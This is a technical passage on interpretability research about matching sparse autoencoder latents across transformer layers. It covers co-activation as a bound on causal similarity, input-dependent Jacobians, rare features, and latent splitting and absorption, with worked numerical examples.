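### When the Jacobian depends on the input

In a real transformer the Jacobian varies between prompts, and the two factors no longer separate:

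$$s(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[z_jz_k\,(J_\ell(x)d_j)^\top(J_m(x)d_k)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[z_j^2\|J_\ell(x)d_j\|^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[z_k^2\|J_m(x)d_k\|^2\big]}}$$

Co-activation is an upper bound on causal similarity when the Jacobian is constant, but not when it varies between tokens. Suppose latent $j$ is active on tokens of types A and B, latent $k$ is active on types A and C, and all three types are equally common. If every activation has strength 1, the co-activation is 0.5. If both latents have the same effect, but it is three times as large on type A as on B or C, the causal similarity is $9/(9+1) = 0.9$. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore weight each activation by the size of its effect when they compute the upper bound.

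Using averaged maps for the second factor can produce worse errors. Take two equally common contexts, with both latents always active at strength 1:

| | Effect of latent $j$ | Effect of latent $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | $(1, 2)$ | $(1, -2)$ |
| Context 2 | $(1, -2)$ | $(1, 2)$ |
| Average | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |

The average effects are identical, so the formula with averaged maps gives a causal similarity of 1. But in each context the inner product of the effects is $1-4=-3$ and both squared lengths are 5, so the true causal similarity is −0.6.

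A researcher could use co-activation and the averaged map to choose a few candidates, then compute the full expression for those. This requires one derivative per prompt in the direction of each decoder vector, and only on text where the latents are active. But removing a strongly active latent is a large change, so actually ablating it could still give a different answer.

### Common causes, rare features and the choice of text

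Two latents can be active together because a third feature activates both. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge this, and the results from Pythia suggest it's a serious problem. Every triple tested there had passed filters based on shared activity, yet 85.5% had no strong effect, even by a lenient standard.

Ablation is the natural way to test for causes, but it can also miss real ones. If either of two earlier latents is enough to activate a later one, removing only one of them will not stop it from activating. Removing likely groups together would reveal this, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of latents.

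Features that always occur together are a harder case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that without further assumptions, no training objective based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them. The SAE may then learn a single latent for both, and comparing activations afterward cannot separate them. Text in which one feature occurs without the other would help, if such text exists.

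Rare features give unreliable estimates. A latent that is active on one token in a million appears about ten times in 10 million tokens. Between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 small, 86% of all pairs of latents were active together at most ten times in a sample of that size. Using 100 million tokens changed the correlations by only 0.0002 on average, but most correlations are near zero, so this average is weak evidence about the rare pairs. Collecting extra text on which a particular latent is active would be more efficient. Uncertainty estimates should also be based on resampling whole documents, because tokens from the same document aren't independent. Even then, Suvorikova and colleagues found in simulations that their 95% intervals covered the true value much less often than they should when a few rare documents had a large influence.

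Results also depend on the chosen text. Balcells and colleagues found an early latent for the word *evidence* in general and a later one for evidence in court. The two could look identical on legal documents but would be easy to tell apart on scientific papers.

Suvorikova and colleagues measured a small effect of this kind. They trained five SAEs with different random seeds on a very small language model and computed how much the SAEs disagreed, using a cost based on co-activation. Disagreement was reliably higher, by 2.6%, on stories about families than on stories about animals. About a third of this difference came from changes in co-activation, and the rest from changes in how strongly each latent was active. Larger models showed no consistent difference. The two sets of simple stories are fairly similar, though, and comparing code with conversation might show a larger difference. Reporting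 matches separately for several kinds of text would show which matches hold generally.

### Splitting and absorption

When one latent splits into several, let $p_i$ be the share of the original's mean squared activation that falls on the tokens of new latent $i$. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the co-activation of the original and latent $i$ is $\sqrt{p_i}$. If the *France* latent from the previous section splits into three equal parts, each has a co-activation of 0.58 with the original. Co-activation reaches 0.95 only if one new latent takes over at least 90% of the original's mean squared activation. For rare latents, Pearson correlation is almost equal to co-activation, so some of the features that seemed to disappear in GPT-2 small may have split, as Balcells and colleagues also suggest.

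Absorption is harder to recognise. Suppose the earlier SAE has one latent for animals in general and another for dogs, and both are active on the word *dog*. In the later SAE, the *animal* latent is inactive on dogs, and the *dog* latent adds the contributions of both. SAE training can favour this because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. If the contributions are perpendicular and of length 1, a common sparsity penalty is 2 when two latents add them separately and 1.41 when one latent adds their sum.

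Let $\varphi$ be the share of the earlier *animal* latent's squared activation that falls on dogs. If the two earlier latents' activations are proportional on dogs, the co-activations are:

| | Later *animal* latent | Later *dog* latent |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier *animal* latent | $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$ | $\sqrt{\varphi}$ |
| Earlier *dog* latent | 0 | 1 |

With $\varphi = 0.6$, the earlier *animal* latent has a co-activation of 0.63 with the later *animal* latent and 0.77 with the later *dog* latent, so picking the highest value wrongly matches it to *dog*. One-to-one matching finds the correct pairing here because its co-activations sum to 1.63, compared with 0.77 for the other pairing. However, it can't represent one latent splitting into several.

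Suvorikova and colleagues instead allow a latent to have several partners. They give each latent a mass proportional to its mean squared activation, then distribute the mass of one SAE's latents among the other's in the way that minimises a total penalty, with a lower penalty for pairs with higher co-activation. In their idealised models, this recovers the shares $p_i$ for a split and $\varphi$ for absorption. In one real example, 98.75% of the mass of a latent for words such as *mom* and *dad* went to a similar latent in another SAE, but made up only 54.76% of the second latent's mass, so the first latent corresponds to roughly half of the second. These results are for SAEs at one site, but the calculation uses only activations and could be applied across layers.

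Direction can also help when a latent splits into parts with the same direction, because a high cosine after transport would identify all of them despite their low co-activation. In the absorption example, however, the decoder vectors of the two *dog* latents have a cosine of only 0.71, while their co-activation is 1.

### Matches on ordinary text and the effect of an intervention

Co-activation avoids the silent matches that Bal found when matching by direction, because a latent that never fires has no co-activation with anything.

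But co-activation is measured on ordinary text and doesn't predict what happens when an experimenter adds a feature's direction where the feature would normally be absent. Suppose latent $k$ is active on every token where latent $j$ is, because both respond to the same earlier feature. Adding $d_j$ may then not activate $k$ at all. The map restricted to tangent directions has a similar limitation, since it describes only changes that occur in the data.

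Co-activation isn't defined for a steering vector unless the vector is the decoder vector of some latent, because otherwise it has no activations on ordinary text. One could add the vector and record which later latents respond, but that would measure its effect rather than predict it.
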